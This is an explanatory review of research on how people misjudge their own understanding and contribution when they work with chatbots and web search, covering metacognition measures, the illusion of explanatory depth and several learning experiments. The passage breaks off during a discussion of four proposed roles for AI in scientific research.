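# How people misjudge their own understanding and contribution when they work with AI

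## What can be misjudged, and how the error is measured

People who work with an AI system judge how good the result is, how much of it they understood, and whether they could have managed alone. Researchers have found that many of these judgments are wrong, often in consistent ways. Their work draws on human-computer interaction and on the psychology of memory and learning, where researchers have compared people's predictions about their own learning with the results since at least the 1960s. Many of the experiments with AI used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, or an older model. Current models make fewer mistakes, so findings about how people judge themselves may hold up better than findings about how far off they were.

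A hypothetical student works through 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with a chatbot. She pastes in each problem, reads the reply, sometimes argues with it, picks an answer and records how sure she is. At the end she guesses that she got 17 right, but she got 13. She also believes that she would have got 12 right without the chatbot, that the chatbot alone would have got 15, that she now understands how such arguments work, and that most of the reasoning was hers.

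The student is invented, but the setting comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), in which 246 people solved 20 such problems with GPT-4o in a panel next to the questions. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one prompt per problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-step slider. On average they got about 13 right and overestimated their score by about four. The researchers also asked them how well they would do without the AI, and how well the AI would do without them.

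The student's five beliefs concern different things, and each needs its own check:

- Her assisted performance is how well she does with the AI available. Counting the right answers settles it. On other tasks the measure might be the quality of an essay or the minutes it took.
- Her unaided ability is how well she would do without the AI. Nothing in the session shows this, so the researcher has to give her comparable problems with the chatbot switched off.
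- Her understanding shows when she explains why an option follows, or solves a new problem with the same structure. A right answer proves little here, since she may have copied it.
- The AI's accuracy comes from running the same problems through the model alone.
- Her contribution is the hardest to establish. A chat log shows who wrote what first, but not what she had worked out in her head before she typed.

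A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another, because the underlying facts can move in opposite directions. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in maths by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse in exams than a control group. A student in that experiment could have judged her assisted work accurately and still misjudged what she could do in the exam.

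The five also overlap, which makes results easy to misread. If the student copies every answer, her assisted score is the chatbot's score. Her overestimate of four points then reflects too high an opinion of the chatbot and may not reflect her opinion of herself. A better model also changes the size of the error, even if her guess stays the same. If she still guesses 17 with a model that brings her score to 19, she underestimates it by two.

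### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is the judging and steering of one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the concept in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own thought processes (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, 2024). Most later researchers adopted the framework in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person reads, remembers and solves problems. The meta-level contains a model of what is going on at the object level. A person updates this model by monitoring the object level, and uses it to control what happens there.

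For the student, the sense that she follows an argument is monitoring. Moving on to the next problem, rereading, asking the chatbot again and overruling it are all control. Control depends on monitoring for information about how the work is going, so a mistaken self-judgment can do practical harm. Nelson and Narens give an example from an earlier experiment by Nelson and Leonesio. College students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it on the test. They recalled 49%. They had evidently stopped studying items because they felt they had learned them. The students could study each item only once, though, so the figure may be a poor guide to ordinary revision over several days.

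Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, whose self-reports are still worth studying. They compare people to telescopes. Early astronomers assumed that the telescope gave them a true picture, whereas a specialist in optics examines the telescope to find out where its picture is accurate and where it distorts. Asking the student for her score and then marking the test likewise checks how accurately she judges herself.

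Working with generative AI gives people more to monitor. Tankelevitch and colleagues liken the user to a manager delegating to a team, who has to decide whether to delegate, know what she wants, put it into words, and assess what comes back. The user therefore needs a realistic view of her ability to do the task without AI, to prompt, and to spot a bad answer. The argument is theoretical and builds on earlier user studies, so it does not establish how often people fail at any of this.

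### How people judge what they know

One natural theory is that people judge how well they know something by directly sensing the strength of the memory. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, call this the direct-access view. On this view, learners detect a memory's strength as it forms and can stop studying when it is strong enough. This would explain why people often predict their recall fairly well, since the same memory strength would determine both the prediction and the recall.

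The rival account, which Koriat helped to develop, is that people infer what they know from cues rather than sensing it directly. These cues include how easily they took in the material, how quickly an answer came to mind, how often they have gone over the material, and what they believe about their own memory. Some of these inferences are deliberate, as when someone reasons that she is bad with names. Others rest on experience alone, as when material feels known because it was easy to process and the person does not notice that the ease produced the feeling.

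The evidence that people infer the strength of a memory from cues comes from cases where the cue is misleading. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz asked people questions and then had them predict whether they would later recall each answer without prompting. People were more confident about the answers that had come to them faster, but they recalled those answers less well. This result is hard to explain if people gauge memory strength directly. In a later experiment, Koriat, Bjork, Sheffer and Bar told learners that the test would come at once, after a day or after a week. Actual recall fell steeply with the delay, but the learners' predictions stayed the same. Yet when the researchers asked a separate group to estimate how much learners would remember after each interval, the estimates closely matched actual forgetting. So people know that memories fade, but they don't apply that knowledge to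 their own predictions when the material in front of them feels familiar.

Koriat and Helstrup add that such cases are exceptions. Learners generally predict their recall with moderate accuracy because the cues are usually good ones, and quick retrieval normally does go with knowledge. Similarly, according to the *Metacognition* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ease of processing often accompanies a correct answer but can create an illusion of correctness when people reason in a hurry.

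If people judge their own knowledge from cues, as the cue-based view holds, then anything that changes the cues without changing the knowledge should make the judgment less accurate. A chatbot that supplies a clear explanation in seconds might have this effect, but whether it does, and by how much, is a question for experiments.

### Bias, calibration and sensitivity

Researchers collect self-judgments in two main ways. They can ask for one overall estimate after the test, or for a confidence rating after every answer. With an overall estimate the error is a subtraction:

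bias = estimated score − actual score

For the student this is 17 − 13 = +4 answers out of 20, or +20 percentage points. A positive number means overestimation. For a group, researchers average the estimates and the scores and subtract one average from the other. With a rating on every answer, the equivalent is:

bias = average confidence − share of answers right

A group's bias can be near zero even when its members judge themselves badly. If half of them guess four too high and the other half four too low, the errors average to zero. Fernandes and colleagues therefore distinguish bias, the systematic part of the error, from noise, the random scatter around it.

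The same cancelling can happen inside one person's answers, which is the reason for a separate measure of calibration. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, level by level: of the answers someone was 70% sure about, about 70% should be right. One way to put a number on the mismatch is to take the gap at each confidence level, ignore its sign, and weight it by how many answers fall there:

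calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers at that level) × |confidence − share right at that level|

Sensitivity concerns whether confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random and ask which had the higher confidence. The usual measure, the area under the ROC curve or AUC, is the chance that the right answer wins, with ties counting half:

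AUC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

A value of 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The name comes from a graph that plots, for each confidence level, the share of right answers at or above that level against the share of wrong ones. The area under this curve equals the probability in the formula. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* describes how to construct the curve for a five-point scale of wagers.

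Three imaginary people, each with 20 answers, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Person | Confidence and results | Bias | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% sure of every answer; 18 right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Boris | 80% sure of his 10 right answers, 60% sure of his 10 wrong ones | +20 points | 40 points | 1 |
| Chitra | 90% sure of 10 answers, 7 right; 50% sure of the other 10, 7 right | 0 | 20 points | 0.5 |

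Ana has 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which makes 36 possible pairs. All of them are ties, so her AUC is one half. Boris's average confidence is 70% but only half his answers are right, so his bias is 20 points. His calibration is even worse, because he was underconfident about his right answers (80% against 100%) and far too confident about his wrong ones (60% against 0%). But in each of his 100 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence. Chitra is 20 points overconfident on half the test and 20 points underconfident on the other half, and these errors cancel out to give a bias of zero.

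Which error matters depends on the decision. If Boris reviews the ten answers he felt less sure of, his review will include every mistake he made. Ana's confidence doesn't help her find her two mistakes. But she knows how good her work is overall, while Boris would misjudge whether his is fit to hand in. Someone checking a chatbot's answers one at a time needs Boris's sensitivity more than Ana's lack of bias.

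The slider in the law-school experiment ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a person who set it at 70 did not necessarily mean that they had a 70% chance of being right. Calculating bias and calibration from such a slider requires assuming that they did. AUC does not require this assumption because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Asking people to estimate how many answers they got right also avoids it.

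AUC also has an advantage over an ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases can distort such correlations, whereas AUC, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains, does not depend on whether someone generally prefers high or low ratings. But AUC tends to change with how well people do the task, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) lists task performance among the things that a good measure of metacognitive ability should be independent of. AI assistance usually changes task performance, so a difference in AUC between people with and without a chatbot need not mean that the chatbot changed their self-knowledge. AUC estimates also become less reliable as models approach perfect scores, because there are few wrong answers to compare with the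 right ones, and AUC is undefined when there are none.

Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. The 2025 assessment uses "metacognitive bias" for average confidence, without subtracting performance, and Tankelevitch and colleagues use "calibration" and "bias" as synonyms. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* nearly does the same, equating high calibration with low bias. By that standard Chitra would count as well calibrated, although neither of her confidence levels matches her results.

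### The illusion of explanatory depth

All of these formulas need answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and understanding is harder to mark. In the best-known solution, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) had people rate their understanding, try to explain, and then rate their understanding again.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of what understanding a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7 would look like. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four items and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism,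 read an expert's explanation, and gave a further rating.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Johnson and colleagues later used data from two of the original studies to calculate an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate drop. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. When they tested knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films, ratings fell little or not at all. This contrast is the most informative part of the work because, if people were simply overconfident about everything, their ratings for capitals should have fallen as their ratings for can openers did.

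Keil's explanation is that people hold rough theories of how kinds of things work and mistake these for detailed knowledge. Someone who can say which disasters are linked to climate change may assume that she could also explain how greenhouse gases trap heat. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and may judge her understanding by that easier standard. Education doesn't reliably prevent overestimation. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday topics. This fits the idea that people's ratings partly reflect what they think they ought to know.

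Regression to the mean might also explain the drop in ratings, since unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second try whatever happens in between. Wilson notes that nobody had tested this explanation directly. Ratings for facts and procedures stayed steady, which suggests that regression to the mean isn't the full explanation, but only to the extent that those ratings started out equally high.

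*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things they had not explained. Ratings also fell, though less, among people who had only copied out an explanation. In Wilson's experiment, ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, and a week later participants again showed part of the illusion. So the fall in a rating doesn't cleanly measure how badly someone misjudged the thing they explained. Part of it seems to occur because struggling to explain one mechanism makes people warier of claiming to understand any.

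It therefore helps to have a measure other than participants' own ratings. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested what people know about bicycles and found frequent, serious mistakes, such as the belief that the chain goes round the front wheel as well as the back. Bicycle experts made fewer errors but still made some, and so did people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test. These errors are firmer evidence of shallow understanding than a changed self-rating on a seven-point scale. To show that people also overestimate their understanding, a researcher needs both their ratings and their test results.

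### Two labels from the AI literature

"Illusion of understanding" is the broader term, and it means believing that one understands something better than a test shows. Education researchers used it before anyone applied it to AI. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, for instance, takes the term from earlier work on learners who wrongly assume they have understood a topic. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett brought it into the debate about AI in 2024, in an article on scientific research. "Attributional ambiguity", as Kim, Yu and Yi use it in a 2026 paper, refers to a situation in which it is unclear how much of a result came from the person and how much from the AI. The error occurs when someone resolves this ambiguity wrongly, and misjudging her contribution can then lead her to misjudge her unaided ability.

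Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, group the two together as "metacognitive failures in human-AI interaction" and add their own finding that people overestimate the time AI saves on simple tasks. The grouping is reasonable, but the evidence is not all of one kind. Yu and colleagues mostly compared the average prediction of one sample with the average result of another, and they point out that they did not directly measure any individual's monitoring. Their design can reveal a bias in a population, but not which people were wrong about themselves or whether those people had any sense of when they were wrong.

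## Mistaking access to answers for understanding

Suppose someone wonders why cloudy nights are warmer than clear ones and searches for the answer online. An explanation appears in under a second. She reads it, it makes sense, and she goes back to what she was doing. That evening she would say she knows why cloudy nights are warmer, but there is a fair chance she couldn't explain it.

Researchers mostly think this error begins when the answer arrives before she has got far in searching her own memory, so she stops searching. Had she kept going, she would probably have found that she knew something about clouds holding in heat and not much else. The explanation she reads instead is easy to follow, and because people judge what they know partly by how easy it feels, she feels that she knows it. She can look the answer up again whenever the search engine is within reach, so the error shows only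 when she has to manage without it.

If this is right, delaying the answer or making people try for themselves first should weaken the feeling of knowing. People who have had help should also overestimate how well they will do without it. Psychologists tested some of these predictions on web search well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### Web search

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports the best-known experiments, nine in all, each with between 152 and 302 online participants. In the basic design, some participants searched the web for explanations of things such as how a zipper works, while others worked on the same questions without searching. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

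The change of topic matters because people who have just read about zippers do know more about them, so a higher rating on that topic might be accurate, but the reading taught them nothing about tornadoes.

To control for differences in what people read and how long they spent on it, Fisher and colleagues gave some control participants the text that the searchers would find, and kept the time the same. The searchers still rated themselves higher, but people who went straight to a page through a link, without searching, did not. People whose searches turned up nothing useful also gave themselves higher ratings, which a gain in real knowledge would not easily explain. The researchers also checked whether participants had taken the question to be about how well they could explain tornadoes with web access. They showed participants brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which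 looked most like their own brain while answering. Those who had searched picked scans with more activity.

However, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and colleagues never measured how well people could explain anything. Random assignment partly makes up for this, because two large groups formed by chance should know about the same amount about tornadoes. If one group rates itself higher, at least one of them has misjudged itself, but the ratings can't show which. Searching may have raised one group's opinion of itself, or facing the zipper question without help may have lowered the other's, much as explaining one thing makes people warier of claiming to understand others. The second possibility seems less likely when searchers are compared with people who read the same text,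 since those people had an explanation in front of them. But that comparison still doesn't show how much the searchers overestimated their understanding.

Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, reported eight experiments with 1,917 participants in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). Some people answered general-knowledge questions with Google and others from memory. The Google users afterwards rated themselves higher on "cognitive self-esteem", which, as Lew and Flanagin (2024) describe it, covers memory, intelligence and the ability to find information. Using Google could reasonably raise people's ratings of their ability to find information, but these users also became more confident in their own thinking and memory. They also predicted that they would know more in future without the internet. Ward thinks constant connection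 blurs the boundary between what people know and what they can look up, according to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*.

Ward also tested the idea that a fast answer cuts short people's search of their own memory. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that participants who had to write down their own answer before searching became less confident and predicted lower scores. Delaying the search results also reduced participants' inflated confidence. Both results fit the idea, but the delay may have lowered confidence by making the search feel laborious and unpleasant, whether or not participants used the time to consult their memory. Making people write an answer first is the better test because it forces them to find out what they know.

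In a further experiment, Ward showed people 70 questions, 50 of which they had already seen, and asked whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Those who had used Google were less accurate than those who had used Wikipedia, and more often said they had known an answer that they had found online. So mistakes about where an answer came from seem to explain at least some of the inflated confidence.

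### Replications and rival explanations

Pieschl (2021) had people write out answers to questions from Fisher and colleagues, then scored the answers, which the earlier work had not done. People who used the internet overestimated how good their answers were by more than people who didn't. Dunn and colleagues (2021) used factual questions and found that people judged their performance more accurately without the internet.

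Mattes and Pieschl then repeated Pieschl's test with 166 people, who each answered four questions, two with the internet and two without. Participants had 15 minutes per question and could not copy and paste. Before and after writing each answer, they rated their confidence in giving a good one from 1 to 7. Two raters who did not know which answers were written with the internet scored how fully each answer explained the mechanism, and the researchers subtracted this score from the confidence rating. The results below are for the two answers that participants judged by their own standards.

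| When participants judged their answer | Average overestimate with the internet | Without it | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 0.60 points | 0.25 points | 0.19 standard deviations |
| After writing | 0.55 points | 0.25 points | 0.16 standard deviations |

These differences are much smaller than the 0.55 standard deviations in Pieschl's original study. The reported p values of 0.031 and 0.035 are consistent with one-sided tests; the usual two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.07. The replication found differences in the same direction as the original, but it is weak evidence on its own.

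It also concerns a different belief from the one Fisher and Ward studied. Participants with internet access were judging answers they wrote with that access. If they overrated those answers, they misjudged their assisted performance, but they may not have overestimated what they could have written alone.

Mattes and Pieschl suspected that part of the apparent overestimation came from unclear standards. A good answer to "How do tornadoes form?" is different for a schoolchild than for a meteorologist, and someone who aims at the first will look overconfident to a rater who expects something nearer the second. For the last two questions, they therefore asked participants to judge themselves using the raters' scoring guide. Overestimation fell, most clearly in judgments made after writing with the internet. Participants always got the guide after answering questions without it, so practice might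 explain the drop, but the researchers report comparable results when they compared separate groups in one of their samples. I think they are right that unclear standards matter. But a lenient standard should inflate people's judgments with and without the internet alike, so it can't easily account for the gap between the two.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, more directly challenge the idea that people confuse the web with their own minds. They first replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not explain the difference. In the last of their four experiments, some participants did no searching but saw a list of results, including the short previews that search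 engines show under each link, before they read the explanations. These participants were as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that glimpsing a text makes it feel familiar when people later read it, and that they mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

This would explain why Fisher's participants did not rate their own understanding higher when they followed a link, since a link comes without previews. It explains less well why people rated themselves higher after searches that found nothing useful.

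Eliseev's dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age* (2022), reports nine experiments that extend the same idea. Searching raised confidence when it felt easy but lowered it when it felt hard, as when people looked up translations or solved word-search puzzles. Searching did not improve learning and sometimes impaired it. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, likewise attribute inflated confidence in one's own knowledge to the ease of finding things online. If this is right, the internet produces the illusion only because it makes so many answers easy to get, and a clumsy enough search tool would make people less confident in their own knowledge.

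Access to outside sources does not always make people claim to know more. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, lists six studies in which such access created an illusion of knowledge, but notes that researchers have not always replicated the finding, citing a study by Ferguson and colleagues as the exception. *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*, a Neuroscience News article, describes an experiment from the same laboratory. About 100 people said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. For half of the session, they had internet access and had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. They were less willing to say they knew an answer when they had access.

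These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Fisher and Ward asked people about themselves after a search, whereas these participants decided before each search whether to rely on memory. If they said "I know", they had to give an answer that might be wrong, but if they said "I don't know", they got one that was almost certainly right. Risko, who led the research, suggests that finding out the answer is rewarding and may weaken the desire to offer one's own. A person could well be cautious about claiming to know something when the web is available and overconfident after using it. Still, the result rules out the simple claim that being online makes people think they know more.

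A related finding has held up less well. A much-cited 2011 paper in *Science* reported, among other things, that hard questions make people think of computers. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* describes a failed attempt to replicate this result. The result concerns what people think of when they are stuck, so we can infer little from the failed replication about how they rate their own knowledge.

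Overall, the web-search evidence supports a modest effect, found by several laboratories, that depends heavily on how easy the search feels. As the review of physicians' expertise points out, overrating one's memory may be fairly harmless for a doctor who will have the same reference tool at work. It would matter more in an emergency or an exam.

### What chatbots add

A search engine leaves its user to choose a page and find the relevant part. A chatbot writes the explanation to order, in fluent prose, and it can also do the whole task. The user then has a finished essay or a working program in front of her, which looks like evidence of what she can do. On the other hand, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and explain the same thing in five different ways, so she may really learn more from it. An experiment therefore has to separate two effects:

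change in bias = change in estimated unaided score − change in actual unaided score

The changes in actual and expected scores both compare people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. Chatbot users might score ten points lower. If they also expect to score ten points lower, they have learned less and know it. If they expect no difference, their bias has risen by ten points. A poor result on an unaided test gives only the change in actual scores, so it can't by itself show an illusion of understanding.

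In a maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised with GPT-4, with a modified version that gave hints rather than answers, or with their usual materials (the control group), and then took an exam without help. Students with ordinary GPT-4 scored higher than the control group in practice but lower in the exam, yet in surveys they did not think that they had learned less. Students with the modified version did about as well in the exam as the control group, but thought they had done better. Both groups therefore overrated themselves relative to the control group, although survey ratings of this kind can't be converted into exam points.

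GPT-4 also gave wrong answers to around half of the practice problems, so students may have done worse on the exam partly because it taught them badly. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but whether it would harm learning less depends on whether students think about its answers. They have even less reason to do so when the answers are correct.

Other studies show a gap between the quality of people's work and their learning, but provide less evidence about what people believed. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 university students research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a problem, using either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and justified their recommendations less well. Low effort might lead a student to think she has understood, but effort ratings don't measure how much students think they know. A student can find a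 task easy and still be aware that she skimmed it.

*Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (Yi, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a similar result from a randomised study by Fan and colleagues. Students with ChatGPT improved their essays more than students who had a human expert, a writing-analysis tool or no extra support, but did not gain correspondingly more knowledge. Fan and colleagues called this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students put less effort into planning and checking their own work. Students may know they are doing this, though, so it is different from an illusion of understanding.

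Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without it, those developers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The developers with the assistant also did not finish the task significantly faster on average. Among them, those who asked the assistant to explain the code it had written did better on the quiz than those who simply handed the work over. Again, the quiz scores alone don't show that people overestimated their understanding, because a developer who let the assistant write everything might have expected to do badly.

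### Losing the assistant partway

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these recent studies, with three experiments and a total of 1,222 participants. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others alone. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

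These figures probably overstate the damage. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement with the AI but not without it. The second experiment avoided this flaw by excluding people based on a test that everyone took unaided at the start. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen and then removed it, so that both groups lost a sidebar. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people again performed worse after AI help.

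In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied with how people said they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But people chose how to use the AI, and someone who cares about getting better at fractions might both ask for hints and try harder at the end, so the comparison can't establish that asking for answers caused the difference.

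The AI gave correct answers throughout, so AI errors can't explain the result, and a better model would not have helped these participants. They missed the practice that people in the control group got by working through the problems and seeing the correct solution whenever they got one wrong.

Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a short session of getting answers from an AI can leave people worse at a task, but they don't show that people fail to notice this and feel competent until the AI is gone. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone who falsely believed she had learned to multiply fractions should have tried the problems instead of skipping them. Someone who skipped a problem may have judged, correctly, that she couldn't do it, or may not have wanted to do by hand what the AI had been doing a minute earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret skipping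 as a loss of persistence.

### When students judge the effect correctly

The strongest counter-evidence comes from an experiment that measured both learning and beliefs about it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay about it. The researchers let some students use AI, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) already open on their computers, and barred the rest from using it. All the students took a test without help straight afterwards, and almost all came back about a week later for a second test and essay, also without help.

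The students with access to AI learned more, scoring 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test and an estimated 3.9 points higher a week later. The first figure is probably somewhat too high because these students also broke the test rules more often, which the researchers calculate could account for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules at the second session, but the later gain is less certain. Its p value is 0.068, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a gain of about eight points.

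Although the students with AI learned more, they rated their knowledge almost exactly as the control group did on a scale from 0 to 10, both after studying and a week later. This is the opposite of what the illusion predicts.

After the ten-question second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other condition. The difference between the two estimates is the effect that a student attributes to AI. They also asked the students about other students.

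| | Students without AI | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of own score | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Expected effect of AI on own score | +25.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Expected effect of AI on others' scores | +14.2 points | +11.2 points |

The actual average score was 51.2%, so both groups underestimated themselves by roughly 14 points. The students with AI estimated their scores 0.6 points lower than the control group did but scored about 3.9 points higher, a change in bias of about −4.5 points. If anything, AI access made them underestimate themselves slightly more.

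The control group, who had studied without AI, made the large error. They thought AI would have gained them two and a half extra questions out of ten, more than six times the estimated effect. Students who had been allowed to use it put its effect at about a third of a question, close to the estimate. This looks more like inflated expectations of a tool that people didn't get to use than confusion between what the tool could answer and what they knew. Access to the AI seems to have corrected students' expectations for their own scores, but they still expected too much of it for other people.

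The result is limited as evidence about the mechanism. The students gave their estimates after an unaided test, which is supposed to expose the illusion, so they might have been more optimistic an hour earlier. However, they had also rated their knowledge right after studying, before any test of what they had learned, and that rating shows no inflation either. About 30% of the students with access to AI did not use it, and some of them would naturally report that it had made no difference. An accurate average can also hide many individual errors.

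How these students used AI may matter more than any of this. Among those who used it, 61% used it only as an aid, mostly asking it to explain things, and 9% only had it do the work for them. Those 9%, a handful of people, handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. Contractor and Reyes do not report separately what this small group believed about its own learning, though one would most expect to find an illusion there.

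Students in ordinary courses may use chatbots less carefully than Contractor and Reyes's participants, who were paid for good results and had a fixed amount of time, so they gained little by finishing quickly. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools in university courses, and found that students mainly used the tools to extract answers. They often pasted in assignment questions word for word when the tool was part of the course. When it was optional, use was concentrated before exams, with 59% of a semester's interactions falling in a single exam week. These students resemble Liu's answer-seekers more than the Middlebury volunteers.

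The evidence doesn't establish whether chatbots usually reduce learning or improve it. When Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies, they found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors or compared AI with another kind of teaching, so we can't infer much from the average about a student alone with an ordinary chatbot. But it does show that the harm Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin found is not the typical outcome across experiments. And when people have learned more, they may be right to rate their understanding higher.

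### How rarely researchers measure the belief

Many studies ask learners how much they have gained from AI but have nothing to check the answers against. According to Kobler and colleagues, nine of ten recent papers from a leading computational linguistics venue that tested AI teaching systems on real students relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning. Research on harm has a similar weakness. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) looked specifically for documented harms and found 21 empirical papers about AI, most of which relied on self-reports. If AI distorts people's view of their own learning, a survey will record that distorted view as a benefit or a harm.

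Yi and colleagues documented the problem most thoroughly, in a review of 60 studies of AI and metacognition in language learning. All 56 of the studies published after ChatGPT came out used questionnaires or other self-reports, and 37 used nothing else. Of the 16 recent studies that compared learners with and without AI, 13 reported better metacognition with AI, nearly always meaning that learners described themselves as planning, monitoring and evaluating more. Only one of the 60 studies measured whether learners judged themselves accurately, by comparing their predicted performance on each item with their results. The AI in that study was an automated system that diagnosed errors in learners' work, not a generative one.

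Yi and colleagues say that a test of inflated self-assessment needs at least a comparison group without AI, a record of what learners did, and a measure of how accurate their judgments were. Of the 60 studies, 18 had the comparison group and 20 had the record, but only six had both. None of the 18 with a comparison group clearly let the AI decide for learners what was wrong and whether the result was good enough. Learners who never make those judgments get the least practice at them, and no study in this literature has compared how well they know their own level with how well other learners do.

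## Illusions of understanding in scientific research

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools could lead scientists to overrate their understanding too, and that whole fields could share the error and so fail to notice it. The people in the experiments on search engines and chatbots were mostly students or online volunteers, reading about things they knew little about. Scientists should be harder to fool, because they know their subject and have to justify their claims to colleagues and reviewers. But no scientist can check everything she relies on, and she already takes much of it on trust from specialists in other areas.

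For their article in *Nature*, they read recent publications about what AI might do for research, sorted the hopes they found into four roles for AI, and used psychology and the social study of science to work out what might go wrong. The article reports no new experiment. They don't oppose AI in general, and they think the risk may be low when a scientist uses it to write emails, or to write code she could have written herself given enough time.

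### Four roles for AI

Each role responds to a complaint about a different stage of research.

- The Oracle deals with a literature that has grown too large to read. It searches and summarises papers and suggests hypotheses, for example about new materials.
- The Surrogate supplies data that are slow or expensive to collect. A psychologist might put a questionnaire to a language model that answers as hundreds of different people, instead of recruiting the people.
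- The Quant analyses datasets that are too big or complex for humans. Biologists already use such tools to label cell types and the functions of proteins.
- The Arbiter judges finished work. It might screen manuscripts for a journal or predict which published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study.

Using AI in one of these roles creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce large datasets that researchers need Quants to analyse. Together they speed up publication, which leaves more papers for Arbiters to judge and Oracles to summarise.

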